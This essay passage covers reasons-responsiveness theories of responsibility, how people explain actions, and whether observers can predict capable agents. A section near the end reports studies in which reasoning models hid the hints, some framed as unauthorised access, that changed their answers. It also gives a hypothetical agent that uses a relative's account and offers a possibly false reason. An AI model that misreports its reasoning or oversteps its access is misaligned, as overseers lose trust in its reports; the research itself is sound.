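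Reactivity does not require such a pattern. Fischer and Ravizza hold that it is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason can react to any. On their view, the weak-willed shoplifter counts as responsible because he sees the ordinary reasons against stealing and would not have stolen if a police officer had been standing beside him.

The case of the man with the novel is harder for the theory than it first appears. If he does not see prison as a reason to stop, he fails the test of receptivity, as he should. But suppose he recognises all the usual reasons and can bring himself to act only on the one about the novel. He then counts as responsible under the theory, because his pattern of recognition is understandable and he reacts to at least one reason. His strangeness now lies in which reasons he can act on, and the theory requires an understandable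 pattern only in which reasons he recognises.

Mele made a similar point with a more realistic case. Fred's agoraphobia is so severe that he has not left his house in ten years, even for his daughter's wedding, though he would have gone out if the house had been on fire. Fischer and Ravizza reply that Fred's fear is strong but not irresistible, which distinguishes him from someone whose brain another person controls. They consider him responsible for staying at home but would not blame him. Fischer later accepted that the theory could require more reactivity, with "spheres of responsiveness" in which responding only to remote and drastic reasons might not be enough. McKenna also favours a stronger condition, though he acknowledges Mele's point that it is hard to say how strong.

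### Who has to understand the pattern

Fischer and Ravizza test whether an agent's pattern is understandable by imagining a third party who interviews her about real and hypothetical situations. The interviewer judges her answers in the light of her preferences, values and beliefs, which he need not share. But the pattern must also be "minimally grounded in reality", and McKenna describes the interviewer as idealised, sane and reasonable. A perfectly coherent set of delusions could therefore still fail this test.

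Suppose that every October the van driver adds ten minutes to her round to avoid a lane lined with horse chestnuts. Her colleagues think she is odd. In the interview, she explains that falling conkers dented her last van and she had to pay for the repair. She would use the lane in May, and in October too if the company paid for dents or a customer urgently needed medicine. Few drivers care this much about conkers, but her answers fit together and conkers do fall on vans, so she passes easily.

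A driver who avoids the lane because she believes the trees are reporting her movements to the government might give equally consistent answers. If she fails the test, it is because of her beliefs about what is real. The test therefore distinguishes rare conduct from loss of control, provided the interviewer does not confuse the two. A real interviewer could easily mistake an unfamiliar way of life for an unintelligible one, particularly if he stopped asking questions too soon.

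Another limitation of the interview is that the interviewer describes the situations, whereas in everyday life the agent often has to think of them herself. The paper on the shoplifter argues that some autistic people might meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions and yet not be responsible for certain acts, because they find it harder to imagine situations that nobody has spelled out. In one study it cites, 44% of the autistic participants who could answer an explicit "what if" question also passed a test that required working out that a character held a false belief, against 76% of a comparison group. In a later study, autistic children did better when the story stated the false belief outright. These results come from puppet stories and similar tasks, which are very different from situations in which people are blamed. The paper also reports that autistic people distinguish moral rules from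 mere conventions at least as well as others do.

Todd and Tognazzini raise a different problem. In their example, Tony slaps someone to amuse a friend. He can recognise everyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably cannot recognise this victim's pain as one. The theory seems to give the wrong result whether or not his pattern of recognising reasons is understandable. If it is, the theory makes him responsible for ignoring a reason he could not recognise. If it is not, the theory implies that he isn't responsible for slapping anyone else either, even people whose pain he fully appreciates.

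Todd and Tognazzini point out that Tony could be blind to a whole type of reason and otherwise normal, so it may not help to say that nobody can recognise some reasons of a given type and miss others of the same type. They also consider requiring that the agent be able to recognise the actual reason against what she is doing, which is more promising. On this requirement, a good general capacity does not establish control on every occasion, and we also have to ask how the capacity was connected to the agent's situation.

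### More and less responsible

Coates and Swenson think responsibility comes in degrees because responsiveness to reasons does. They compare two friends who fail to collect someone from the airport. Marcia is depressed and could not get herself off the couch. Thomas was watching a favourite film and did not feel like going. Both knew they had promised, and both would have left home for a million dollars or to escape a fire. On the original theory, both meet the conditions for responsibility, but most people would blame Thomas more.

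Coates and Swenson explain this by how much would have to change before Thomas or Marcia acted on a sufficient reason. They use possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. A world is close to the actual one if it differs little in what matters. Thomas would have gone to the airport if the film had been duller, so the nearest world in which he acts on a sufficient reason is close. Marcia would have stayed on the couch in a wide range of circumstances, so her nearest such world is further away and she is less responsible.

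Receptivity also comes in degrees. Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, each rob a convenience store. Noticing a security camera would have deterred either of them, so they are about equally reactive in this respect. But Alexandra has less grasp of moral reasons and of how they fit together, so Coates and Swenson hold her less responsible. They make an exception for people who have dulled their own receptivity. If someone can no longer see why he should respect people of other races because he has spent years choosing to think hateful thoughts about them, they hold that this does not greatly reduce his responsibility.

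The proposal describes Fred better than a simple yes or no. A world where a fire gets him out of the house is far from an ordinary wedding day, so he has at most a little responsibility for staying in. But nobody has an exact measure of the distance between worlds. Suppose a prize company nearly telephoned Marcia with news of a million dollars, missing her number by one digit. A world in which she gets up now seems very close, but she is no more to blame than before. Coates and Swenson say that only the similarity of the causes leading to the act should count, which probably handles this case. However, this requires a view about which causes matter before anything can be measured.

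Fischer and Ravizza themselves treat responsibility as a threshold and say that only blameworthiness comes in degrees. This makes little practical difference for Marcia and Thomas.

### The fallibility paradox

Tony's capacity has a permanent gap, but even a capacity without one can sometimes fail. The philosopher Chandra Sripada uses this fact to challenge the whole approach. He imagines Fei performing a somewhat demanding psychological task over a long series of trials, such as pressing the key that matches the colour in which a word is printed. Fei is deeply committed to doing her best, and the processes that produce her responses are extremely reliable. But she is human, so she will occasionally press the wrong key.

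If she errs on average once in 200 trials, and her errors are independent of one another, the expected number of errors in 1,000 trials is five. The chance of no errors is 0.995 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.7%, and the chance of between one and nine is about 96%. An observer can therefore be nearly certain that she will make a few errors without knowing when, just as the insurer can forecast how many drivers will have a seizure but not which ones.

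The paradox follows from applying the theory to each trial. Fei's process is responsive to reasons even on the trials where she errs, because a reliable process doesn't stop being reliable each time it fails. If she is responsible for acts that come from a responsive process, she is responsible for the errors. But she could not have avoided making some errors however hard she tried, and it seems unfair to hold them against her. Sripada objects that the theory implies people are responsible for too much, and points out that earlier objections involving slips were that it implies they are responsible for too little.

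A defender could reply that a different mechanism operates when Fei gets it wrong. This would be convincing if her mind had wandered or a muscle had twitched, but it is less convincing if the same slightly noisy process produces both right and wrong answers. A defender who attributes every failure to a different mechanism would also have to excuse the weak-willed shoplifter, whose deliberation failed too.

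The theory also allows a defender to accept that Fei is responsible but deny that she is blameworthy, as Fischer and Ravizza do with Fred. However, responsibility then means very little in her case, since she neither chose nor wanted the error and took every care to avoid it.

Another reply is that even if some errors are inevitable, it does not follow that any particular error is. Fei could not have got all 1,000 trials right, but perhaps she could have got trial 612 right, as she did trial 611. The logic is sound, but it is hard to say what she should have done differently on trial 612, given that she was already trying as hard as she had on trial 611.

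Looking at what Fei intended is more promising. Frankfurt (2008), in *Inadvertence and Moral Responsibility*, describes the intuition that people are not morally responsible for consequences of their behaviour that they did not intend. Fei and the shoplifter both failed to do what they had reason to do, but Fei meant to press the correct key, whereas the shoplifter meant to steal. Without further conditions, however, the intuition would also excuse careless people, who do not intend the harm they cause. The answer therefore has to allow for blame when someone took less care than others could reasonably expect, although Fei was not careless in this way.

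Sripada argues that none of the replies he considers rescues the theory. His own "deep self" theory bases responsibility on what an act expresses about the agent, which brings it closer to Hume's appeal to character. The paradox appears to show that responsiveness is not sufficient for responsibility. It is a weaker objection to the idea that responsiveness is a capacity for control, because people can have a capacity and fail to exercise it successfully, as when a skilled pianist plays a wrong note.

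Fei's wrong key-press is therefore uncontrolled behaviour by an agent whose control is intact. The delivery driver makes similar errors. Even if she is careful, she may put a handful of parcels through the wrong doors if she delivers 1,000 a month. Her employer can allow for these errors and ask her to photograph each door, but telling her to be more committed would be pointless.

Sripada connects such errors with loss of control outside the laboratory, including in addiction. Suppose a person trying to give up a drug has a 99.9% chance of resisting each urge, independently of the others. Over 2,000 urges, the chance of at least one lapse is about 86%. A single lapse is therefore poor evidence that the person cannot resist or was not trying.

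### The four drives

During the seizure, the driver fails even the weakest test. If we keep the seizure fixed and vary the reasons, the van swerves whether the road is empty or full of children. She may still be responsible because of something she did earlier. Fischer and Ravizza discuss pairs of people who are equally out of control after drinking, but only one of them is responsible because they reached that state in different ways. They call this way of assigning responsibility tracing. It explains why a driver who ignored her doctor's warning would be responsible for getting into the van, because that decision did respond to reasons.

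The detour passes every part of the test. She took the village road because the bridge was closed, and she would have tried the old quarry road if the village had been flooded. An interviewer could easily understand her reasoning.

Speeding through the pedestrian street also counts as moderately responsive to reasons, since she would have slowed down if she had seen a police car or a child stepping off the kerb. This may seem uncomfortable, but she saw the reasons against speeding and gave too much weight to being late. Moderate responsiveness is the threshold for control, and both the detour and the speeding meet it, so only prescriptive norms can be used to distinguish them.

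A driver who takes her usual route by habit, hardly thinking about it, still counts as in control as long as she would notice a closed road and turn off. In this respect she is much like Frankfurt's coasting driver.

The test concerns what the driver would have done if the reasons had been different, so a single trip seldom provides enough evidence to apply it. The dispatcher can ask her for her reasons, though people sometimes invent them afterwards. He can also check what she did on other days when a road was closed, a customer was in a hurry or the police were nearby.

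## Explaining a surprising act by reasons or by causes

The driver can give the dispatcher her reason for the detour, but she had no reason for the swerve, which a neurologist could probably explain better than she could.

Malle (1997) reports in *People's Folk Theory of Behavior* that people generally explain intentional behaviour by the agent's reasons and unintentional behaviour by causes. A reason here is a belief or desire on which the agent based the decision to act. Many philosophers think reasons are a kind of cause, but Malle contrasts them with "mechanical" causes, such as ice or cramp, which involve no reasoning or decision.

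To test this, Malle asked one group of students to rate how intentional 20 behaviours were and another group to explain them. Four coders then sorted the explanations. The more intentional the first group thought a behaviour was, the more likely the second group was to explain it by reasons, with a correlation of 0.93.

The kind of explanation people hear also affects whether they think the behaviour was intentional. "Anne drove above the speed limit" could describe a choice or an oversight. Participants who read a reason for Anne's speeding judged it intentional, while those who read a cause judged it unintentional. A manager who explains the van driver's speeding to the press can therefore influence whether readers think the driver meant to speed.

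Sometimes people explain where a reason came from, for example by saying that the driver speeds because she grew up among rally drivers. Only 10% of the explanations Malle's participants gave for intentional behaviour were of this type. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of research on how people explain things, notes that such explanations can make someone seem less rational and less in control, because they leave out what the person was thinking.

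The right kind of explanation also helps people decide what to do next. Malle points out that people usually try to change intentional behaviour by changing the agent's reasons, through commands, persuasion or negotiation. If the driver speeds because the company fines her for late parcels, the company could drop the fines, but that would not prevent a seizure.

### Why people ask "why?"

According to Miller, people mostly ask for explanations of events they find abnormal or unexpected, and breaking a norm counts as abnormal. Nobody asks the driver why she took her usual route. The event only has to be abnormal to the person asking, so the dispatcher asks about the detour, but his colleague who heard about the bridge does not.

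Most of the researchers Miller surveys think that a "why" question implicitly asks why one thing happened rather than another that the questioner had expected. "The bridge was shut" answers the dispatcher if he means "why the village rather than the bridge?", but not if he means "why the village rather than the quarry road?", because the closure was an equally good reason to take the quarry road. Some philosophers reply that people also ask "why" out of curiosity, with no contrast in mind, but they agree that unexpected events typically prompt contrastive questions.

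Abnormality also influences which cause people cite. Both the faulty seals and the oxygen in the air were necessary for the space shuttle Challenger to explode in 1986. People cite the seals because oxygen is present at every launch, while faulty seals are unusual.

In a classic experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants read about a Mr Jones, who died when a truck hit his car on the way home, and then completed a sentence beginning "if only". In one version, he had taken an unusual route, and participants tended to wish he had taken his normal one. In another, he had left work early, and they tended to wish he had left on time. Neither choice was wrong, and the truck driver was a teenager on drugs. So if someone hits the van in the village, people may well say the accident happened because of the detour, even though the detour was sensible.

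People also tend to prefer explanations that cite a deliberate act. In another experiment in Miller's survey, participants learned that ice had caused a road accident and that the water had come from a storm, from someone's carelessness or from someone who had sprayed the road on purpose. They rated the deliberate act as the best explanation and the storm as the worst.

Malle describes an analysis of three novels and of students' records of their daily thoughts. It found that 73% of the behaviour that people wondered about in themselves was unintentional, whereas 67% of the behaviour they wondered about in other people was intentional. The driver, for example, might wonder about the seizure, while the dispatcher wonders about the speeding. Malle's explanation is that people know their own reasons, or think they do, but find other people's intentional acts more important to understand than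 their accidents.

### Explanations that repair expectations

One natural view is that we explain something by citing a fact that would have let us predict it. On this view, the closed bridge explains the driver's detour because anyone who had known about the closure could have predicted the detour.

*The Folk Psychological Spiral* (Andrews, 2015) argues that much everyday explanation relies on shared norms about what someone in a given situation should do, rather than on working out the mental causes of an act. Too many combinations of beliefs and desires fit any one act, so people who tried to identify its true causes would often be wrong. In a grocery store, a customer may take a trolley or a basket, or look around and buy nothing, but may not sing an aria or knock over the tinned tomatoes. Knowing these norms is usually enough for people to shop alongside her, even though they can't predict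 from them what she will buy.

Andrews thinks that people who step outside the accepted range have to justify what they did, and that their explanation creates new expectations. In one of her examples, she is late for a meeting and blames the traffic. Her colleagues may accept this, but because she has admitted that the roads are busy at that hour, they now expect her to allow for it, so the excuse only works once in a while. Or she might say she stopped for coffee because she thought nobody would need her for the first few items. If they tell her they did need her, she cannot use that excuse again.

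An explanation can also change the norm. Andrews imagines a group of early humans who know fire only as destructive. After a hunt, one of them pushes all the meat into the flames. The others could treat him as mad, but if they want to keep him in the group, they have a motive to work out what he was doing. They taste the meat, find it better than raw meat, and start cooking.

Andrews's examples show that explanations do more than supply information missing from a prediction. But prediction still matters, because her colleagues will also use her explanation to guess when she will arrive next time. It also matters whether the explanation is true. If she was really late because she dislikes the chairman, leaving home earlier to avoid the traffic won't make her punctual.

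### Whether a reason must make the act look rational

Some philosophers think that explaining an act by reasons always involves presenting it as at least roughly rational. Donald Davidson held that we can describe someone as having beliefs and desires only if we find "a large degree of rationality and consistency" in them. If so, a sufficiently irrational act may have no explanation by reasons, however deliberate it looks.

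In *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative*, Grüne-Yanoff (2008) argues against this view with examples of bad reasoning that still explains what people do. In one experiment, participants see four cards marked A, B, 2 and 3, and are asked which to turn over to check the rule that any card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is the A and the 3, because an A on the back of the 3 would break the rule. Most people turn over only the A. A simple explanation is that they reason from "there is an A" to "there should be an even number", but not from "there is no even number" to "there should be no A". This explains their choice without making it look like good reasoning.

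Another of his examples is wishful thinking. Suppose a warning light comes on in a van the day before the driver's holiday. She believes that if the warning is accurate, the van must go to the garage and she will miss her flight. She badly wants to catch it, so she concludes that the light is faulty and drives on. This isn't good reasoning on any theory, but anyone can follow how she reached her conclusion.

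Grüne-Yanoff proposes that a reason explanation only needs to be intelligible. A general rule, not one made up for a single occasion, must lead from the agent's beliefs and desires to the intention. The rule must also exclude some inferences, because a rule that allowed the driver to infer anything from anything would fit whatever she did and so explain nothing. This standard is weaker than the "understandable pattern" that Fischer and Ravizza require for responsibility, since a consistent wishful thinker could meet it while being badly out of touch with reality.

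Davidson has a strong reply. He claimed only that people must be rational for the most part. We can recognise the card players' mistake because we assume that they understood the instructions, could tell an A from a B and wanted to get the answer right. If they had been as confused about those things as they were about the 3, we would have no grounds for saying that they were trying to solve the puzzle. Davidson compares this with measuring length, which makes sense only if objects obey certain rules. For instance, if one rod is longer than a second and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third.

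Grüne-Yanoff responds that we can explain actions without relying on even quite basic norms of rationality. Most theories of rational choice require that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa also prefers tea to cocoa, but there are workable theories of choice for people who systematically break this rule. He accepts that it makes no sense to say that someone believes something and its opposite at the same time, but he thinks such limits apply to anyone building a theory, as they do in physics, and are not standards of good thinking that the agent has to meet.

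His examples seem to show that a particular act can be explained by reasons without being rational. They do not show that a thoroughly irrational agent could have reasons, because in each example most of the person's other beliefs and aims are rational. So when someone makes a strange decision, we cannot tell from its strangeness alone whether to look for a reason or a cause.

### The physicist who refused medication

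This problem had serious consequences in the Supreme Court of Canada case *Starson v. Swayze* (2003). Scott Starson was exceptionally intelligent and had done remarkable work in physics. He had been in and out of psychiatric hospitals since 1985, most often diagnosed with bipolar disorder. After he was found not criminally responsible for making death threats, a review board ordered him detained for 12 months. His doctors proposed several drugs, including antipsychotics and mood stabilisers.

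Starson refused medication. He had taken it before and complained that it dulled his mind and made him less creative. His doctor judged him incapable of making the decision, and Ontario's Consent and Capacity Board agreed. A judge overturned the Board's finding. The Court of Appeal upheld her ruling, as did the Supreme Court by six votes to three.

Ontario law presumes that people can make their own decisions about treatment. Rebutting that presumption requires evidence that the patient is unable to understand the relevant information, or unable to appreciate the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way. The majority stressed that this is a test of ability, so it does not matter whether the decision is wise or in the patient's best interests. They thought that the Board had let its own view of his interests influence its finding.

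The majority also found that the evidence did not support the Board's finding. Starson did not call his condition an illness, but he knew that his brain did not work normally, and he appreciated what the drugs were meant to do. Nobody at the hearing had asked him whether he understood that he might get worse without treatment. The Board had said that he failed to appreciate the risks and benefits, but it had not said whether he was unable to appreciate them. A person may fail to appreciate a benefit because he has poor information or disagrees about the evidence, and neither makes him incapable.

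The three dissenting judges agreed that a patient may reject his doctors' diagnosis and advice. But they thought the Board could reasonably conclude that Starson's illness prevented him from weighing the treatment at all. He said he communicated with extraterrestrials and was helping to build a starship. When a doctor tried to discuss the benefits of medication, Starson replied that there were none. Another doctor tried unsuccessfully to explain to him why two deaths he linked to a drug were not enough to judge it by. The dissenters said he could not appreciate the benefits of a treatment without seeing that he had a condition that needed it.

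Starson had an understandable reason to refuse, since many people would hesitate to take a drug that dulled their minds, especially if thinking was central to their lives. But having a good reason does not guarantee that a person is acting on it. The dissenters suspected that he would have refused whatever the doctors told him, in which case the prospect of a dulled mind may have made little difference to his decision. Without disproving that suspicion, the majority held that the Board had not done enough to justify overriding him. The law puts the burden of proof on those who want to treat a patient against his will.

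Two years after the ruling, his psychiatrist, fearing that he might die, again assessed him as incapable, and the Board again agreed.

### Finding the cause in an accident report

Courts can hear witnesses, but an insurance clerk may have only a driver's brief report of an accident. In *About Norms and Causes*, Kayser and Nouioua look for rules that would let a computer pick the same cause from such a report as an ordinary reader would. They start from the idea that people explain an accident by pointing to a departure from the norm.

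Some departures from a norm explain an event better than others. In one example, a child runs into the street and a driver swerves and hits a parked car. Attributing the crash to the driver's loss of control would be misleading, because she swerved to obey the more important norm of not harming people. Kayser and Nouioua identify the child running into the road as the cause.

They divide a report into a series of states, numbered in order. For each state t, the rules work out what each driver must do and what each is able to do. One kind of basic anomaly, which the program treats as the cause, then has this form, as Kayser and Nouioua set out in *Representing Knowledge about Norms*:

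Must(F, X, t) and Able(F, X, t) and Holds(F′, X, t+1) and Incompatible(F, F′) → Anomaly

Here X is a driver, F is something X has to bring about, and F′ is what happens instead. If F is stopping, then in words, the driver had to stop and was able to, but did not.

The other kind does not require a broken duty. If something unforeseeable, such as oil on the road, makes a driver lose control, the rules classify it as a "disruptive factor" and treat it as the cause. If the driver could have foreseen the loss of control, this rule does not apply, and the program has to search for another cause.

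When a driver had to do something but was no longer able to, the rules treat this as a derived anomaly and look for its source in an earlier state. In one report, a driver overtaking a parked vehicle met a car coming the other way. The oncoming car stopped, but the overtaking driver was going too fast to stop in time and scraped along its front bumper. Since he could not have stopped at that point, the program works back to what stopping would have required. He should have been driving slowly enough to stop, and he could have braked earlier, so the program gives his failure to slow down as the cause.

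Under similar rules, an unforeseeable seizure would be the cause of the van's swerve. If a doctor had told the driver not to drive, the search for a cause would go back to her decision to get into the van. For the speeding, the search would stop at once, because she was required to slow down and could have. The detour would produce no anomaly unless it ended in an accident.

Nouioua, in *Why did the accident happen?*, reports that a working version of the program with about 200 rules found the expected cause in all 60 reports in a collection. However, the test covered only the reasoning that follows translation, because the part that would translate ordinary French into logical statements was unfinished. Kayser and Nouioua had also acknowledged that they wrote their rules after studying the reports, so the result could not show how well the rules would work on new ones.

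The model also relies on the rule that drivers normally do what they must, a shortcut that merges the statistical norm with the prescriptive one. This assumption is sensible for stopping behind a stationary car, but poor for keeping to the speed limit on a ring road where nine in ten drivers speed. The model also does not represent why a driver broke a rule. It would give the same cause whether the van driver sped to finish her round or to frighten someone, a difference that would matter to her employer.

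### When an AI system gives its reasons

Drivers who write to their insurers often describe events in the way that most plays down their own responsibility. Malle makes a similar point about a schoolboy who has started a fight and gives whatever reasons are most likely to calm his teachers. Listeners protect themselves by checking the reasons against what else they know. If Anne says she went to the kitchen to fetch water for Ben's plants, Ben may ask since when she has cared about his plants, or why she was watering them at four in the morning.

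An AI system that writes fluently can produce an account that passes such checks even if the account is false. Miller distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a system reached a decision, from a justification, which gives reasons to think the decision is good but may not describe how the system reached it. Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

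Many recent language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether this reasoning was faithful by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch. In such cases, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Some hints included a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude mentioned these hints 41% of the time and R1 19% of the time.

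In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time, which suggests that it leaned towards "yes" first and then fitted the argument to that answer. The rate of such contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

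The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible because the studies measured different things. Arcuschin and colleagues counted contradictions in the model's answers to ordinary questions, while Chen and colleagues looked only at answers that a hint had changed. A model may rarely contradict itself and still fail to mention something that influenced its answer. Newer models have replaced those in both studies, so the exact rates may not hold for current systems.

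Unfaithful reasoning is not evidence that a model's behaviour was random. The researchers showed, by adding or removing the hints, that the hints changed answers in a regular way, even though the model's written reasoning was a poor guide to this cause.

The owner of the software agent that buys printer ink could do something similar. Suppose that after using the relative's discount account, the agent writes that it did so to stay within the spending limit. The owner can set a much higher limit and rerun the errand in a test copy of the shop. If the agent still logs in to the relative's account, the limit was probably not the reason.

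## The view that capable agents surprise us in their means but not their ends

The owner of the ink-buying agent may not know which shop it will use next but still be fairly sure that ink will arrive. Some AI safety researchers think this is typical of capable agents, and that observers can often foresee the result even though they can't foresee each step.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI safety researcher, set out this view in a series of blog posts that includes *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict each turn, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city and took different turns.

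People usually predict where a process will end by working through its steps, as astronomers do with the planets. Yudkowsky instead predicts that he will reach the airport without predicting each turn, because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the roads and plans well enough to get him there.

Yudkowsky is a weak chess player, so if he watched Kasparov play an ordinary grandmaster, he would guess either player's next move the same way, by picking the best move he could see. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is a belief that Kasparov will probably win. He cannot predict all of Kasparov's moves, because if he could, he could play as well as Kasparov by making those moves himself.

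### The randomised chess player

Random behaviour is also hard to predict, and in 2008 Yudkowsky devised a thought experiment to distinguish it from skilled behaviour. The article *Vingean uncertainty* on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI safety, gives a version with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997.

Suppose the dispatcher plays a little chess. In each position, he gives a probability to every move Deep Blue might make. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using his probabilities, so if he gives a move 60%, RandomBlue plays it 60% of the time. His forecast on every turn is therefore the same for both machines. He should still expect Deep Blue to beat him easily. But he should expect to beat RandomBlue, because he always plays the best move he can see and RandomBlue plays it only some of the time.

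Suppose that on each turn the dispatcher gives a total probability of 5% to moves that seem to throw away a piece for nothing. If his forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that things he gives 5% happen 5% of the time, each opponent will surprise him with such a move about twice in 40 turns. The chance that RandomBlue makes at least one is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. RandomBlue gives up pieces in any position, so these moves are usually the blunders they appear to be. Deep Blue gives up pieces in positions where doing so works, so its moves are usually sacrifices that the dispatcher has not understood.

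The dispatcher should therefore interpret an odd move differently depending on which program played it. Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest, so an odd move from it is evidence that the move is better than it looks. If RandomBlue played the move, the dispatcher can conclude only that an unlikely number came up.

The dispatcher can consistently forecast the same moves from both machines but different results, because he cannot calculate where each move leads. An observer who could would know which sacrifices were sound, and would no longer expect the same moves from both. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes Yudkowsky's conclusion that the unpredictability of intelligence is "not at all like noise or randomness". The dispatcher will be able to tell which kind of opponent he is facing from the results of a few games, though perhaps not from a single surprising move.

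In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed how much random choice can weaken a model's chess play. They trained small language models to forecast the next move in human chess games, using only games by players up to a certain rating (a number that rises with playing strength). Such a model can draw each move at random from its forecast, as RandomBlue does, or it can nearly always play the move it forecasts as most likely.

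One chess model trained on games by players rated no higher than 1,000 reached a rating of around 1,450 to 1,500 when it played its likeliest move. That move matched a strong engine's first choice 29.6% of the time, compared with 22.6% when the model drew its moves at random in the same positions. Playing the likeliest move also raised the engine's estimate of the model's chance of winning by about two percentage points, with much of the gain coming from a small number of positions.

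Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, a model that draws at random from its forecast can never beat the best player it imitates. Its forecast is an average of what the k players would do, so its expected score is the average of theirs, and an average cannot exceed the highest number in it:

(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k ≤ max(R₁, R₂, …, R_k)

When a model plays the likeliest move, it is in effect taking a vote among the players it learned from. If the players blunder in different places, the vote discards most of the blunders, but it cannot discard mistakes that most of them share. A model that learned from players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. The researchers attributed this to less variety in those players' moves. If AI failures are mostly erratic, as some researchers expect, a vote over several runs should remove many of them.

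The experiment differs from the thought experiment in that its models imitated weak players rather than a master. But it isolates the harm from noise well, because a model had the same knowledge whichever way it played.

### Vingean uncertainty and cognitive uncontainability

Vingean uncertainty means being less sure of a more capable agent's exact actions but more sure of their outcome. The name comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who attempted a story about superhuman intelligence. According to Vinge, the editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author cannot work out exactly what a much cleverer character would do.

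*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a related idea. An agent is cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds, and so cannot say precisely what it can and cannot do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on who is thinking about it and on the domain. A novice playing a strong chess program cannot imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows that it will not overturn the board.

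In a simple enough domain, superior intelligence gives no advantage. Anyone who knows the basic strategy of tic-tac-toe can draw against a perfect player.

An agent can also be uncontainable without being more capable than people. Yudkowsky points out that a program may search options that people find hard to think about and still be less capable than people overall. He thinks many anecdotes about the surprising things algorithms do fit this description. So when a program surprises its designers, they should not assume that it is more capable than they are.

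Yudkowsky calls an agent strongly uncontainable when it can use facts people do not know, so that they would not recognise its plan as a good one even if they saw it. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house could have understood a plan to run river water over the walls, but not a sketch of an air conditioner.

In *Vingean Agency*, Abram Demski emphasizes how much this depends on the observer. Suppose Bob knows that Alice wants cheese and thinks that she knows everything he knows and more. He cannot predict which way she will walk, but if she turns left, he can conclude that there is probably cheese on the left. If Bob becomes much smarter than Alice, he can calculate her path and no longer needs to think about what she wants. Most people are between these two positions when they watch ants. They could work out how the ants follow a trail, but it is easier to say that the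 ants find the food.

Demski describes this as a kind of agency that disappears when someone looks at it too closely. That seems misleading if it suggests that Alice loses anything, because only Bob's best way of predicting her has changed.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned the remark about copying Kasparov's moves into a general proof. He claims that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a smarter-than-human system will do to achieve its aims, even if they know what those aims are. The proof is by contradiction:

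1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then the person can make the same decisions, and so is as smart as the superintelligence.
3. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
4. So the supposition is false.

To be as smart as the system, the person would have to match all of its decisions, not just a few. So even if every step of the argument is sound, it shows only that the person fails to predict at least one decision. Most decisions could still be predictable, and the others might not matter much.

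A capable agent's particular choices can be easy to predict. When Deep Blue's king is in check and has only one legal reply, a beginner who knows the rules can predict it with certainty. A dispatcher can predict most of a van driver's turns from the record of her past trips, although she knows the roads far better than he does. He could drive her usual round by copying those turns, but he would not know which turns to take on a new one.

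Someone might also be able to predict a system without being as smart as it is, by using a computer. Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) discusses the time hierarchy theorem, a result in computer science implying that some computations have no large shortcut. A forecaster with far less computing power than an agent may therefore be unable to work out the agent's choices in advance. But Aaronson points out that if Alice wants to predict Bob, she needs only slightly more computing power than he has.

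Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the idea more carefully. It covers only domains too complicated for perfect play, and says that people cannot predict a superhuman program's exact moves "without machine aid". One reader commented that a person could work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. That is true in principle, but the person could not finish even the first move before the tournament ended.

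If a copy of the ink-buying agent orders 61 cartridges in a test shop, the owner gets a useful warning before the real agent places an order. A defender of Yampolskiy might say that the owner has watched the system decide, not predicted what it would do. This may be a fair use of "predict", but the distinction makes little difference to someone who wants a warning.

Yampolskiy accepts that people can use statistics to predict such systems better than chance. In a later survey, *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), Brcic and Yampolskiy list the result as proved but not rigorously, and question the definition of "superhuman". They add that the proof leaves room for occasional predictions that are imperfect but precise enough, and ask how much predictability would be sufficient, which seems the more useful question.

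Chess offers some evidence on how often weaker players can anticipate a stronger one. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the internal calculations of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play far better than any human. They looked for ideas that seemed to be missing from human games and made puzzles from positions that called for those ideas. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve them.

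The grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25%). After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they chose its move in 24 of 51 new puzzles based on the same ideas (47%). The researchers had picked the positions for being unfamiliar, and the players would probably have done better on ordinary ones. The evidence of improvement is tentative because there were only four players, and the researchers acknowledge that the new puzzles may have been easier or that the players may simply have learned to look for odd moves. But even the first 13 matches are hard to reconcile with the idea that a weaker mind cannot predict a stronger one's choices.

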